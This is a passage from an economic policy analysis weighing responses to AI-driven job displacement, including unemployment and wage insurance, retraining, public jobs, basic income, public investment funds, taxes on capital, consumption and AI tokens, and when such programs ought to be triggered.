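| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support; new taxes; possibly basic income or a public investment fund; more public spending on work such as teaching and care |

If unemployment reached around 10 percent, Anthropic would also support regulation that slows displacement, provided that it applied to all firms. When it announced the framework, the company committed $200 million to research on promising public policies and $150 million to a fellowship program for people early in their careers.

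Unemployment insurance has the advantage that it already exists and pays people whatever the cause of their job loss. It generally replaces about half of a worker's former pay, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. In the extreme scenario, someone who can find a job only outside knowledge work would search for more than two and a half years on average, so benefits would run out long before most of these searches ended.

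The usual objection to longer unemployment benefits is that they weaken the incentive to look for work. Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that people search harder when their benefits are about to end. Anthropic cites studies of the Great Recession and the pandemic in which extended benefits did little to discourage job search. Both findings can be true, because searching harder helps less when there are few suitable jobs. A more serious limitation is that unemployment insurance pays nothing to people who find work at lower wages.

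Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference when they take a lower-paid job. A US program for workers displaced by trade paid half the difference, for up to two years, to those aged 50 or older. It lapsed for anyone who lost a job after June 2022. Research found that the program raised employment and earnings in the short run, and Anthropic notes that savings on unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts appear to have covered its cost. Results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Wage insurance can also seem unfair, because two people doing the same job for the same pay would receive different amounts if one used to earn more. Limiting it to job losses caused by AI would be difficult, because employers rarely have a single reason for a layoff.

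Retraining could do more than any payment if it worked well enough. If people could change occupation freely, everyone's wage in the extreme scenario would be about 7 percent above the no-AI path, and knowledge workers would need no compensation. Existing programs fall far short of that. Dynan and colleagues describe a mixed record, with the best results from short programs that screen applicants and train them for jobs that local employers need to fill. The trade program's training and other support raised participants' earnings, but the effect faded within a decade. As a share of GDP, the United States spends less than a fifth as much on training and job placement as the average advanced economy.

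If suitable jobs remained scarce, the government could create some. Dynan and colleagues suggest jobs caring for children and older people, because this work needs little equipment and demand for it is growing. They cite a survey that asked 12,000 Americans about a world where machines did almost all paid work. In that world, 39 percent preferred guaranteed public jobs and 31 percent preferred a universal cash payment. Public employers would have to avoid displacing private ones that do the same work, and in the extreme scenario they would compete for staff with occupations already short of workers.

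### Basic income

A universal basic income would pay everyone the same amount whether or not they worked. It would reach people whom unemployment and wage insurance miss, and nobody would have to prove that AI had caused their losses. The main objection is cost. Dynan and colleagues calculate that $15,000 a year for each person would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defense and interest.

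The payment would cost almost half of the $10.9 trillion that AI adds to GDP in the extreme scenario, and nearly twice what AI adds in the substantial scenario. AI's gains could therefore cover it only if they were extremely large. The payment would also go to the electricians and investors who had gained most, although higher taxes could take the money back from them. Replacing existing benefits with the payment would reduce the cost but move money from poor families toward people with middle incomes.

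Studies of smaller payments have found that they reduce work modestly or moderately. It is unclear whether a payment large enough to live on would have a similar effect. Dynan and colleagues point out that having fewer people who want to work would matter less in an economy with a permanent shortage of jobs.

### Public ownership

The government could also give people a share of capital income by building up a public investment fund or putting stock into individual accounts. Advocates argue that a later Congress would find it harder to reverse ownership than to change a tax rate, and that companies have less reason to hide profits from their owners than from the tax authorities. People may also regard a dividend as their own income rather than welfare.

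A large enough fund would be hard to build by 2030. At the extreme scenario's net return of 8.3 percent, a fund would have to own about a quarter of all US capital to pay knowledge workers 11.6 percent of no-AI GDP each year. That much capital would be worth more than a year's GDP. Buying it with debt would be risky because returns might not stay high.

Anthropic proposes extending the accounts that the federal government now opens for children at birth, first to young adults and workers in exposed occupations, and eventually to all working-age adults. It concedes that the accounts grow too slowly to cushion near-term job losses, and so recommends starting early. The existing accounts can hold only index funds. Anthropic wants them to include shares in AI companies, and as an AI company it has an interest in wider ownership of such shares. These holdings would spread the gains if AI companies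 did well, but they would tie people's savings to one risky industry.

An index fund, however, would exclude privately held companies, which by one estimate account for 19 percent of US corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000. A public fund that invested in such companies early would have to judge which ones would succeed, and would sometimes lose money publicly. Politicians might also use the fund's shareholder votes to steer companies for their own purposes.

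### Taxes on capital and on consumption

Higher taxes on capital would fall on its owners, the group that gains most. Congress could raise the corporate tax rate, or end the rule that cancels tax on an asset's past gains when its owner dies. ITIF objects that such taxes would discourage investment in AI and research, and would help China. Investors can also move their capital to countries with lower taxes.

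In the Anthropic model, workers would bear much of the burden of a tax on capital income. Investors supply less capital when they keep less of the return, so its rental price rises and wages fall. By the paper's first-order equations, with a supply elasticity of 3, a small tax on all capital income lowers wages by about 78 cents for each dollar it raises. If the government gave workers the whole dollar, they would be about 22 cents better off. With an elasticity of 1, wages would fall by 55 cents and workers would gain 45. Taxing capital therefore helps workers more when its supply is less elastic, which is also when AI harms their pay most.

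A tax on economic rents would not reduce investment, because rents are returns above what investors need in order to invest, such as profits from a monopoly or from owning a unique dataset. Korinek and Lockwood favor taxing rents heavily but admit that rents are hard to identify, because a high profit may only be the reward for a risk that paid off.

Consumption taxes also avoid discouraging investment, but they take a larger share of income from people who spend everything they earn. The government could offset this by paying everyone a cash sum or exempting a basic amount of spending. Retirees would pay tax again when they spent savings from income that was already taxed.

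Some proposals would tax AI directly, for example by the token, the unit of text in which providers measure use. Peter McCrory, a co-author of the scenarios paper, compared such a tax to one on carbon or tobacco, according to a report by Zhao (2026) for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. On that view, the tax should discourage firms from automating too much. Korinek and Lockwood would tax only consumers' use of AI as long as people remain the main consumers, because taxing firms' use would distort production. Their tax has a different purpose and would not slow the automation of office work, since it would exempt businesses.

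### When to act

Dynan and colleagues point out that waiting would let governments aim their response at problems that have already appeared. But much of the debate about Chinese imports came after the damage was entrenched, and in their last scenario the owners of capital might by then have enough political power to block a response. They suggest starting small versions of several programs now, such as adjustment assistance and a public investment fund, or passing laws that take effect automatically once unemployment or capital's share of income crosses a set level.

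A program triggered by unemployment might not start even if most of the gains from AI go to capital or pay falls sharply. In the substantial scenario, owners of capital receive about 90 percent of what AI adds to GDP, but unemployment in 2030 is only 4.6 percent, below the lowest level in Anthropic's framework. If pay adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, knowledge workers' pay would be 42 percent below the no-AI path while unemployment was 3.1 percent. Anthropic acknowledges that pay can erode without job losses and recommends watching wages and the labor share as well. A trigger based on capital's share could start a program meant for automation when something else raises that share, as in the year to mid-2026, when prices and profits jumped and the official labor share fell by 1.7 points.
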